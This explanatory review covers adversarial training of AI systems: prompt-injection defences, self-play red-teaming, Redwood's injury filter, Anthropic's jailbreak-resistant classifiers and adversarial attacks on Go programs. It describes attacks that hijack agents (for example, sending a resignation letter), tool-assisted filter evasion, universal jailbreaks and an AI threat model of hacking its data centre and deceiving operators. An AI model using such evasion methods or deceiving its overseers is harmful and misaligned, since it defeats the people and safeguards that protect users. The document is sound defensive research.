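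In three of the four comparisons, the model trained on the larger collection of attacks was hijacked more often. For example, PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks on Qwen3-4B and RL-Hammer found 4,282, but after reinforcement learning the model trained on PISmith's attacks had the weaker defence. *PIPETTE* attributes this partly to both searches narrowing to rewordings of a few strategies. The evidence is thin, because the largest gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11 and the other three comparisons differ by only one or two tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates apply only to known weak spots.

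*PIPETTE*'s training method gives feedback on individual pieces of the agent's output as well as on the result. It also teaches the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. Zorz reports that after this training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of clean tasks, slightly more than before. Ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who revised their attempts about 250 times exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

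### Keeping the model useful

Whether a refusal is over-refusal depends on the attack. The model should refuse when the user asks for something harmful. But if an outsider has planted instructions in a user's email, refusing to read the email stops the attack but also denies help to a user who did nothing wrong.

Developers mix ordinary tasks into the training data to prevent over-refusal. Harmless requests that look suspicious are especially useful for this, because a model can't handle them correctly by reacting to alarming words. Developers also need other ordinary material to maintain the quality of the model's answers, which may get worse after safety training even if the model answers every harmless request. A test that only counts refusals would not reveal this decline.

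Developers also choose how often to search again. They can collect attacks once and train on them, or alternate between searching and training. If the phases are long, the attacker keeps refining attacks on a version of the model that will soon be replaced, and the model trains on attacks that may not resemble the next ones. Updating more often avoids this but requires running the attacker during training. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, update the attacker and defender together at every training step.

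### One model in both roles

Their method, Self-RedTeam, uses a single language model as both attacker and defender. Each round has four steps:

1. In the attacker's role, the model receives a seed prompt, which is a plain request, and rewrites it to be harder to handle correctly.
2. In the defender's role, the same model answers the rewritten request.
3. A judge model called WildGuard decides whether the request was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal.
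4. Reinforcement learning updates the model's parameters using the scores of both roles.

In each role, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the other role does not see this reasoning. Liu and colleagues also rescale each role's scores separately, which they found critical for one model to learn from opposite rewards.

The underlying objective is

$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

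where $\pi_A$ is the attacker's strategy, $\pi_D$ the defender's, and $r$ the score of response $y$ to request $x$. The game is zero-sum, which means that whatever one side gains, the other loses. The score has two parts. The defender gains $h$ for a harmless response and loses $h$ for a harmful one. It also gains $f$ for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses $f$ for the opposite.

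| Request | Defender's response | Defender's score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | $h+f$ |
| Harmful | Answers without giving anything harmful | $h-f$ |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | $-h-f$ |
| Harmless | Gives a harmless answer | $h+f$ |
| Harmless | Refuses | $h-f$ |
| Harmless | Gives a harmful answer | $-h+f$ |

If every seed were harmful, the defender could win this game by refusing everything. Half of the 26,000 seeds are therefore harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a request for a program that reads public government files resembles a request for one that deletes government files. The attacker can also win by making a harmless request look so suspicious that the defender refuses it, but it loses points if it turns a harmless request into a harmful one or the reverse. Half of the seeds of each kind go directly to the defender, so that the model also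 trains on unaltered requests.

Liu and colleagues add 30,000 ordinary examples, with answers that the model itself wrote before the safety training. In a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, these examples preserved the quality of general answers but reduced the safety gains on one set of disguised requests. Before training, the model's answers to general requests beat those of GPT-4o in 36.9% of comparisons. The figure was 21.0% after self-play alone and 38.1% with the ordinary examples. Harmful responses to the disguised requests fell from 74.2% to 27.2% with self-play alone, but only to 37.2% with the added examples.

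### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem about the game's equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. The theorem assumes that refusing always scores zero and that every unsafe response scores below zero. It states that at equilibrium no prompt draws an unsafe response. The proof takes four steps:

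1. The defender could refuse everything and score zero against any attacker. At equilibrium it has no better option than its current strategy, so its average score $v$ must be at least zero.
2. Suppose that some prompt $x_0$ nevertheless draws a response that scores below zero.
3. The attacker could then send $x_0$ every time, which would push the defender's average below zero and therefore below $v$.
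4. This would be an improvement for the attacker, but at equilibrium no such improvement exists. So there can be no such prompt.

The theorem covers every prompt, even a prompt $x_0$ that the attacker has never tried, because it requires only that the attacker could switch to $x_0$.

The argument applies to the scores used in training if $h$ is larger than $f$, because refusals then always score above zero and harmful answers always score below zero. If $h$ equaled $f$, a harmful answer to a harmless request would score zero, and the proof would not rule it out.

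A larger gap is that the proof treats the defender's response to a prompt as fixed, whereas language models usually sample their responses. For a defender that samples, the same four steps show only that its average score on each prompt is at least zero. If a harmful response scores −1 and a perfect one +1, a defender that responds harmfully to some prompt one time in ten, and perfectly otherwise, averages +0.8 on it. The attacker gains nothing by switching to that prompt if $v$ is no higher than 0.8. The theorem can therefore hold even when the defender responds harmfully to a prompt often enough to matter a great deal in use.

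Training also may not reach an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee that it will. Their runs stopped after 200 steps and included a penalty for moving far from the original model. The defender's responses to its own attacker were harmless nearly 100% of the time, which they take as a sign that training was approaching the safe region the theorem describes. But on a separate set of disguised requests, the five trained models still gave harmful responses between 21% and 54% of the time, so a defender can evidently beat the attacker it trained with while still being far from safe against every prompt.

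The seeds also limit what the proof guarantees. Its third step requires an attacker that can send $x_0$ every time, but the attacker in training must stay faithful to whichever seed it receives. Liu and colleagues interpret such requirements as constraints on the players, so an equilibrium would protect against any attacker that respects them. That protection might not extend to a kind of harm that none of the 26,000 seeds covers.

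Finally, a response counts as safe if the judge labels it safe. If WildGuard mislabels a harmful response as safe, the defender is rewarded for it. To check whether the gains depended on this judge, Liu and colleagues trained one model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard. It did better than the version trained with WildGuard on eight of eleven safety measures. Other models also judged the tests with adaptive attacks. So the gains probably don't depend on WildGuard, although several judges can miss the same harmful responses.

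### What self-play achieved

Liu and colleagues trained five models, including a version of Llama 3.1 with its safety training removed. The 14 benchmarks are 11 fixed tests and 3 attack programs that adapt to the model. The table gives results from three of the fixed tests, before and after training.

| Model | Harmful responses to disguised requests | Harmful responses to plain requests | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered |
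|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 7.2% → 2.0% | 99.2% → 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 16.3% → 4.4% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 5.6% → 1.0% | 99.2% → 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 16.3% → 4.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 74.7% → 4.8% | 99.2% → 80.6% |

The paper's headline result is that training reduced successful attacks by up to 95%. Reductions of that size came on plain harmful requests, most of which the ordinary models already refused. On the disguised requests in the table, the reduction was between 38% and 76%. The adaptive attack programs, which Liu and colleagues ran on the three Qwen models, were harder to stop. One of them, which spreads its attack over several messages, succeeded on 76% of 50 harmful goals against the 14-billion-parameter model before training and 66% afterwards.

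Over-refusal stayed low in most cases, but it depended on details of the training. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 52.8% of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests when it was trained without the private written reasoning. Liu and colleagues also tested a version of Llama made safe by a different method, which trains on the model's internal activations. It resisted attacks very well, but on a different test it answered only about one of 250 harmless requests, compared with about 231 (92.4%) before that training.

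Results from attacker-only training support the case for updating both the attacker and the defender. When the defender never changed, 86.3% of the attacker's prompts relied on the same tactic, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play. The attacker with a fixed opponent also preserved the intent of its seed prompts less often, doing so in only about 60% of its rewrites.

The comparison with defender-only training, in which the model practised on a fixed set of requests, is less clear. When both conditions included the ordinary examples, self-play did better on most of the nine tests of harmful requests for three of the five models. For Qwen2.5 7B it did better on three tests and worse on five, and for the standard Llama 3.1 8B it did better on two and worse on six. On the disguised requests in the table above, self-play did better for all five models. The rate for Qwen2.5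 14B was 37.2% with self-play and 50.5% with defender-only training.

That test comes from the same dataset as the seeds. The defender-only models also appear to have trained only on the plain seeds, so they never practised on disguised requests. Part of self-play's advantage may therefore come from training on any disguised requests at all, rather than from having an attacker that adapts. A fairer comparison would train the defender-only models on a fixed set of disguised requests from an earlier attacker.

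Using one model for both roles saves memory, and self-play took only 44–48% longer than defender-only training when both ran without the ordinary examples. But the roles can interfere with each other. The standard Llama model refused about 25% of the time when asked to play the attacker, apparently because its safety training carried over, while the Qwen models almost never refused. The finished model has also been trained to write attacks, so Liu and colleagues recommend extra safeguards before releasing it.

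### How Google trained Gemini

AI companies run similar loops on agents that read email and browse the web. Most of the failures involve indirect prompt injections, which arrive in material that the agent retrieves.

Shi and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 on the corrected responses described above and added reinforcement learning. They first generated conversations with a wide range of tools, histories and kinds of private information, so that the model would not learn a defence that worked only in one setting. Their attack programs then produced thousands of successful injections to insert into these conversations. The researchers kept some tools out of the training data to test whether the defence would carry over to them.

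The benefit of the training carried over only partly. Averaged over three attack programs, the success rate was about 47% lower against Gemini 2.5 than against Gemini 2.0. The strongest program's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% in an email task whose tool was in the training data, but only from 100% to 94.6% in a calendar task whose tool was not. Another program's rate fell from 98.6% to zero in the calendar task, so a developer who had tested only with that program would have thought the problem was solved.

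Shi and colleagues suspect that greater ability made Gemini 2.5 harder to protect, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow planted ones better. They also added the warning to the trained model's prompt, which cut the strongest program's success in the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone had held it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so in this case most of the protection came from the warning. The warning is not a complete solution either, because users sometimes want an agent to share private information with people they trust.

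The training may protect somewhat against unknown kinds of attack but, as Shi and colleagues point out, nobody can say how much. Their published tests were also narrow. They were mostly in text, and each used a single planted message meant to cause a single extra action. Shi and colleagues therefore assume the model will sometimes be fooled and want safeguards around it as well.

### How OpenAI trained its agents

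OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a faster loop for the company's browser agent. An attacker, which is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how the agent would react. The attacker sees the agent's reasoning and actions, and can revise the injection several times before submitting it. OpenAI hopes this will let it find weaknesses before outsiders, who do not see the agent's reasoning. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but an injection led it to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

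OpenAI continually trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed and uses records of these attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards. The company gave no attack success rates from before or after the update. It says prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

GPT-Red, the successor to this attacker, used self-play on a much larger scale. OpenAI trained it against a varied group of defender models that were learning at the same time, using as much compute as some of the company's largest training runs of this kind. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for causing a failure, and the defenders for both resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As with *PIPETTE*'s reward, the defenders therefore gained nothing by giving up. Unlike Self-RedTeam, this arrangement keeps the attacker separate from the model the public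 uses.

GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of test scenarios it had not seen before, compared with 13% for human testers. One class of attack, found by an early version of GPT-Red, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it had been trained on attacks from GPT-Red. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

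The next model, GPT-6 Sol, was still less robust to indirect injections than to direct ones. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures as 99.99% robustness to direct injections and 97.13% to indirect ones. By these figures, the model fails on about one in 35 indirect injections, the kind that matters most for agents that read other people's documents.

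Larger searches also keep finding new kinds of failure. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that spread between agents in simulations when the agents copied them into their emails and files. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company saw no effect outside the simulations and plans to train future models against this behaviour.

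## What happened when researchers tried to remove nearly every failure?

Adversarial training made Google's and OpenAI's agents fail less often, but some failures remained. In 2022, Redwood Research set a more ambitious goal on a much simpler task, continuing stories. It wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, would never write that a character was injured, whatever input it received.

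### A filter for violent stories

A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained further on fan fiction, took three sentences of a story and generated a fourth. A smaller model, the filter, estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, up to 100 times. Ziegler and colleagues attacked and trained only the filter, so the filter is the target model here. A failing input is a passage followed by a continuation that introduces an injury, where the filter accepts the continuation.

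An injury was any new harm to a person or animal, including illness and death, that was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. A sentence also counted if it revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have thought. The researchers chose this task because people can recognise an injury without special training, and a small model can learn to do it fairly well. But no simple program can determine whether a sentence describes an injury, so people had to judge the sentences.

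More than 100 people labelled passages, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. They could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the researchers treated "unsure" as "yes" in training to make the filter cautious. Labellers disagreed with each other on 0.4% of ordinary test passages and 10.2% of passages written to fool the filter.

### Three sources of attacks

The researchers trained a baseline filter on 166,210 passages, chosen so that about 10% contained injuries. They then attacked it in three rounds, each with a different method, and added the results to the training data.

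| Source of attacks | Passages added to training | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Automatic paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with a tool | 4,904 | 62% |

In the first round, contractors wrote passages on a web page that showed the filter's score. They could submit a passage they thought was injurious if the filter gave it a probability below 5%. In the second round, OpenAI's GPT-3 paraphrased these passages, changing names and details, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the filter accepted. People then labelled them, which was much faster than writing new attacks. The paraphrases were the largest source in the table, but most were not injurious, so they supplied fewer real failures than the tool did. Together, the three sources contained roughly 6,000 injurious passages.

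The researchers also tried to train a language model to write attacks. They had no automatic judge to base its reward on, so they rewarded it for passages on which two filters disagreed. Often the filters disagreed because one had flagged a harmless passage, and the attacking model's output became repetitive.

Redwood had also given a theoretical reason to expect little from such an attacker. If the attacker and the filter start with the same knowledge, the attacker should not be able to reliably write injuries that the filter can't recognise. In an August 2022 interview, Filan's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, the interviewer objected that people label the attacker's output, which adds knowledge that neither model had. Ziegler agreed that the argument had been overstated and that such an attacker could help find passages worth labelling.

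### How the rewriting tool works

In the third method, contractors started with a passage that described an injury and tried to reword it until the filter accepted it, without removing the injury.

When a contractor clicked on a word, a separate language model suggested replacements that would fit the sentence. The tool ranked them by how far each would lower the filter's score. If $s(x)$ is the score of passage $x$, and $x_{i\to w}$ is the same passage with its $i$-th word replaced by $w$, the ranking uses

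$$\Delta_i(w) = s(x) - s(x_{i\to w})$$

The replacement with the largest $\Delta_i(w)$ appears first. The tool could also suggest words to insert between existing ones.

To help contractors decide where to click, the tool highlighted the words most likely to affect the score. It estimated each word's influence from the size of the gradient $\nabla_{e_i}s(x)$, where $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents the word inside the filter. A large gradient means a small change to those numbers would change the score a lot.

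Contractors still had to check the meaning, because replacing "stabbed" with "greeted" would probably lower the score but would also remove the injury. The tool considered only one word at a time, so contractors combined its suggestions with their own edits. In one recorded attack, this reduced a passage's score from 0.67 to 0.002 in 23 minutes. At one point during that attack, a clause added by hand raised the score from 0.066 to 0.11, and further replacements then lowered it to about 0.006.

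### Very few failures on ordinary stories

The researchers made the filter as strict as they could without noticeably harming the stories. They set the threshold at about 0.2%, so the system discarded a sentence even if the filter rated it 99% likely to be harmless. At this setting, the filter rejected about a quarter of harmless passages and more than half of the sentences proposed in use. When people compared the baseline system's filtered continuations with unfiltered ones, they preferred the filtered ones 49.3% of the time, counting ties as half, where 50% would mean no difference.

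The strict filter did little harm because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. Ziegler acknowledged in the interview that a task with fewer good answers would probably suffer more from it.

About 2.4% of unfiltered continuations were injurious. The baseline filter alone reduced this to an estimated 0.003%. After all three rounds of adversarial training, the estimate was 0.002%, which is not a measurable improvement.

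The estimates are uncertain because they depend on very few observed failures. The test set had 100,033 passages, of which 2,447 were injurious. The baseline and final filters each missed two of these, while a filter trained only on the handwritten attacks missed three. Counts this small vary a lot by chance, so two misses are compatible with filters of very different reliability. A filter that missed five passages per test set on average would still miss two or fewer about 12% of the time, and a filter ten times as reliable would miss two or more about 9% of the time.

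Some misses also count more than others. If a prompt leads mostly to violent continuations, the system rejects many of them and generates more, and each new one gives the filter another chance to make a mistake. Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving each passage a weight of $1/p$, where $p$ is the share of continuations of its prompt that the filter accepts. If the filter accepts one continuation in 50, the passage gets a weight of 50. One more miss on such a prompt could raise the estimated failure rate considerably. The 95% interval for the baseline's failure rate ran from zero to 0.007%, and the researchers thought this was probably too narrow.

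The result is also uncertain because some of the labels were debatable. The four filters tested missed only four different passages between them, and the researchers considered just one of these clearly injurious. The final filter caught that one. One of its two misses was a remark that a character had not looked well when last seen, which might have meant he was injured, ill or drunk.

### The time needed to fool the filter doubled

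Adversarial training had a clearer effect on deliberate attacks. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the baseline filter and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, they needed 20 minutes and 44 minutes. In their NeurIPS abstract, Ziegler and colleagues reported that the time without the tool tripled, but in the later version of the paper they reported that it rose by a factor of 2.2, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.5.

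The final filter also blocked most of the attacks contractors had designed for earlier filters. Attacks that got past the final filter usually got past the earlier ones too, which suggests that training removed old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

When Redwood Research announced the results in May 2022, it emphasised that finding one failure of the baseline filter would have cost about $10,000 by labelling random passages, compared with about $8 using the tool. A commenter objected that the comparison was unfair, because a person deliberately looking for failures would beat random sampling even without the tool. The times above support the objection, since the tool made contractors only about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

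Another commenter had hoped that adversarial training would make failures many orders of magnitude harder to find, so that nobody could find one unaided. Ziegler replied that he had hoped for more too, and that the project had made more progress on attack than on defence.

The remaining failures seemed milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten successful attacks on each filter, without knowing which filter each attack had got past. The worst attack on the baseline filter described a character who had lost a hand, while the worst on the final filter only implied that a character's father was dead.

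### Redwood's reassessment

The failures were mild mainly because of how the contractors had searched for them. In September 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* reported that a researcher using the same tool had found a blatant failure in about 40 minutes. The continuation began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", and the filter gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious. The contractors had been told to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the passage. This was easiest to do by making the injury ambiguous, so they produced mostly borderline cases, and the filter had few blatant ones to learn from.

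Redwood also found that the filter had not properly learned from the attacks it trained on. People had labelled most tool-assisted rewrites injurious, but the filter gave more than 99% of those held back from training a less than 50% chance of being injurious. It could still block many of them because it rejected anything it scored above about 0.2%. Training had therefore raised the scores of these passages somewhat without teaching the filter that they described injuries. Redwood thought the model, with 304 million parameters, was too small to learn much from about 6,000 examples.

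Even the filter's increased tendency to flag text may have had little to do with injuries. Passages rewritten one word at a time often read strangely, and the filter could have learned to flag strange writing. Contractors using the same tool would then need longer to get past it, but an attacker who wrote natural prose might not. Redwood suspected that this explained much of the measured improvement but did not run an experiment to find out how much.

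Redwood concluded that the tone of its original announcement had been too positive. Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". But Redwood did not think it had shown that adversarial training fails, because poor choices in the experiment could also explain the results.

### What Redwood proposed to change

Redwood's first proposal was to reward attackers for severe failures instead of low scores, and to improve the tool for finding such failures. The failures that matter most would then appear in the training data.

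The researchers also wanted to retrain the filter much more often. They had updated it only once during the tool-assisted round, and many contractors kept using the same few tactics. If they updated it after each small batch of attacks, a tactic would soon stop working and the contractors would have to try others. Frequent updates might also solve the problem of strange writing. Once the filter rejected every passage that looked like an attack, only attacks that looked like ordinary stories would get through. Training on those would leave the filter with no obvious clue except the injury itself.

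The most far-reaching proposal was to change the task so that causing a catastrophe requires competence. For example, an AI system that hacks into its own data centre and feeds false information to its operators has to carry out a series of difficult steps. Redwood's filter, by contrast, could fail simply because it did not understand that a sentence implied an injury. A larger model would make fewer such mistakes, but researchers would learn little from this about preventing malign, or deliberate, failures, which worried Redwood most.

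Redwood argued that such catastrophes should be easier to avoid, because a system cannot carry out those steps by accident and needs no special ability to refrain from them. To study something similar with stories, the researchers could count only vividly described injuries as failures and train the story-writing model itself. A very weak model would almost never write such descriptions by chance, and one that did write them would presumably understand enough about injuries to learn to avoid them.

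Ziegler wished the researchers had trained the filter on a broad definition of injury but tested it against a narrower one, so that a mistake on a borderline case would not count as a catastrophe. He added that even under a narrow definition, injuries would not resemble deliberate misbehaviour closely enough.

The argument about competence concerns what a model can learn once it is trained on the right examples. It doesn't make those examples easier to find, and a competent model might misbehave only in circumstances that the attackers never think of.

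### A filter trained on synthetic examples

Anthropic later built filters to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to train such filters on a wide range of inputs without waiting for attackers to find each failure.

The method starts from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It might permit explanations of school chemistry but forbid instructions for obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and responses for each category. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples, or rewrite them in the style of known attacks, for variety. The researchers also add model-generated attacks and a large collection of harmless text. They then train one filter to check the user's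 request and another to check the response as the model writes it, so the second can stop a harmful response partway through.

Developers can extend the constitution when a new danger appears, and the programs can then generate many examples of it. This gives them some control over coverage, although the examples still depend on the categories and attack styles that somebody thought to include. Sharma and colleagues found that larger filters, more training data and more kinds of rewriting all improved detection. This fits Redwood's suspicion that its filter had been too small and its attacks too few.

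Anthropic's aim was narrower than Redwood's in one respect. It concentrated on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that make a model answer most harmful questions in a subject in detail, rather than trying to prevent every harmful response. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without expertise would need reliable help with nearly all of them, so an isolated harmful answer is much less dangerous than a method that reliably produces them.

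### Testing the first version

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would make a protected version of Claude answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task. A response counted as a success if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports they submitted succeeded on all ten questions, but nine succeeded on more than six. The researchers thought the most successful reports had mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading system.

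This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Redwood's filter could discard half of the story model's sentences because the model wrote replacements, but a chatbot user whose harmless question is blocked gets no answer. Anthropic therefore trained a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of a large set of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

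In February 2025, Anthropic opened a protected model to the public for a week. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to make the model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, feedback a real attacker would not get. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in real use it could have updated them after seeing suspicious activity.

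### The 2026 version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate filters with one that reads the request and the response together. This improved detection but used 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to run it less often. One version checks every conversation with a filter that needs less compute and passes only the suspicious ones to the stronger filter. The final version replaces that first filter with a probe, a simple calculation on the internal activations that the protected model produces anyway. The probe sends about 5.5% of conversations to the stronger filter, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to stop the response.

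The researchers paid people to attack each version. They counted an attack as a high-risk failure if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Cost is relative to the earlier design with separate filters.

| Version | High-risk failures / attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and response | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
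| One filter for both together | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheaper filter first | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe first | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version produced one high-risk failure, which took 30 hours to find. Anthropic estimates that this version costs roughly 1% as much to run as Claude Opus 4. The company says the new version's refusal rate is 87% lower than the 0.38% measured for the original system in 2025. The rate is about a third lower than that of the separate filters in the table.

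The final version clearly costs less, but the improvement in safety is harder to establish because the failures are again so few. If the final version were as vulnerable as the one with the cheaper filter, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 high-risk failures on average, and one or none almost half the time. Even a system as vulnerable as the separate filters would produce one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but attackers build on their earlier attempts, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The questions, rewards and protected models also changed between some of the tests.

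The results also depend on who attacks the system. A Redwood researcher found what the contractors had missed. Similarly, nobody in Anthropic's paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the version whose filter used less compute, but experts outside the programme did. Cunningham and colleagues say these experts needed substantial effort and automated tools. By January 2026, nobody testing the final version had found a universal jailbreak.

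## Does training against known attacks protect against new ones?

Experts outside Anthropic's paid programme broke a filter that the paid attackers had not broken. Training on known attacks is much more useful if it also protects against attacks that nobody has tried yet. This protection is hard to measure in language models because a judge has to decide whether each response counts as a failure, and judges make mistakes. In the board game Go, the rules determine who has won, so no judge is needed. A Go program that outplays every human but loses to an opponent that amateurs can beat has clearly failed.

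### How a weak player beats a superhuman program

Two Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program when these studies began, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

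Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker to beat one fixed KataGo network. The attacker could run that network on any position but had no access to its parameters. It started with random play against old, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it began to win. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It therefore learned where KataGo goes wrong but very little about playing Go well.

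The first attacker got KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. This worked 99.9% of the time, and training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers added a simple rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, then trained the attacker again against the repaired program.

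The second attacker exploits a deeper weakness. It lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside, but it doesn't, and loses the whole ring. This cyclic attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Human amateurs beat the attacker easily, and experts who studied its games learned to beat several superhuman programs with the same pattern.

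Defending a Go program against the attack looked easy. People can understand the attack and explain to a novice how to stop it, so a program far stronger than any human should be able to learn to do so too. Defending a Go program also avoids some of the difficulties of defending a language model. An attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and the program's normal job is already to resist an opponent, so making it more robust need not make it worse at that job.

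### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

KataGo's creator, David Wu, began training the program against the cyclic attack in December 2022. According to the project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, about 0.1% of KataGo's practice games started from positions in which the attack was already under way. The new networks beat the original attacker. But when the researchers trained that attacker further, against a KataGo network from May 2023, it won 47% of games.

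In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more of this training, or a different defence, would withstand new attacks. To do this, they trained new attackers against each defence. The table's last column compares the compute used to train each attacker with the compute used to train its target.

| Defence | Attacker | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute |
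|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Attack positions (December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions (December 2023) | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions (May 2024) | New cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Attack positions (May 2024) | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
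| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different network architecture | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first defence was the adversarial training in KataGo's official training run, which by then had gone on for much longer. The December 2023 network never lost to the original attacker, but it lost to two new ones. One used a slight variant of the original cyclic attack. The other got KataGo to give away two stones expecting to capture one back, although a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. In February 2024, the developer added positions from both attacks to the training. The researchers then trained another attacker against the May 2024 network, and this attacker won by using a bigger, oblong ring. It won 56% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits, about a thousand times the search that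 the December network needed to play above human level.

The percentages in the last column overstate the computation needed to adapt an attack. The attacker that beat the May 2024 network took a total of 3,671 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day's work by a single graphics chip. But 3,378 of those went into the earlier attacker it started from. The adaptation therefore took about 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the 41,511 used for KataGo.

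For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, and then the attacker trained against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the attacker, a far larger share than in the official run. Each version soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it had trained with, given a modest amount of search, and it beat all the earlier attackers too. The last attacker in the series still won 42% of games against the final version.

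That attacker had been trained alongside the defence, so the researchers also trained one that had seen none of the intermediate versions. They started from an early attacker that had not yet learned to form rings. It learned a new way to form them and won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the nine rounds had made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply. They had also made it a weaker player, as the undefended 2022 network won 66% of games against the defended one at equal search.

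The third defence changed the network's architecture, a possible cause of the weakness. KataGo's network was convolutional, so it built up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might have struggled to recognise a large ring as one connected group. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a strong program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without any retraining, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. In total, more compute went into training this attacker than its target, but the retraining took about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the target. The researchers concluded that convolutional networks were not the cause. They suspect self-play, in which a program plays only against opponents with the same blind spots as itself.

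### Why each repair covered so little

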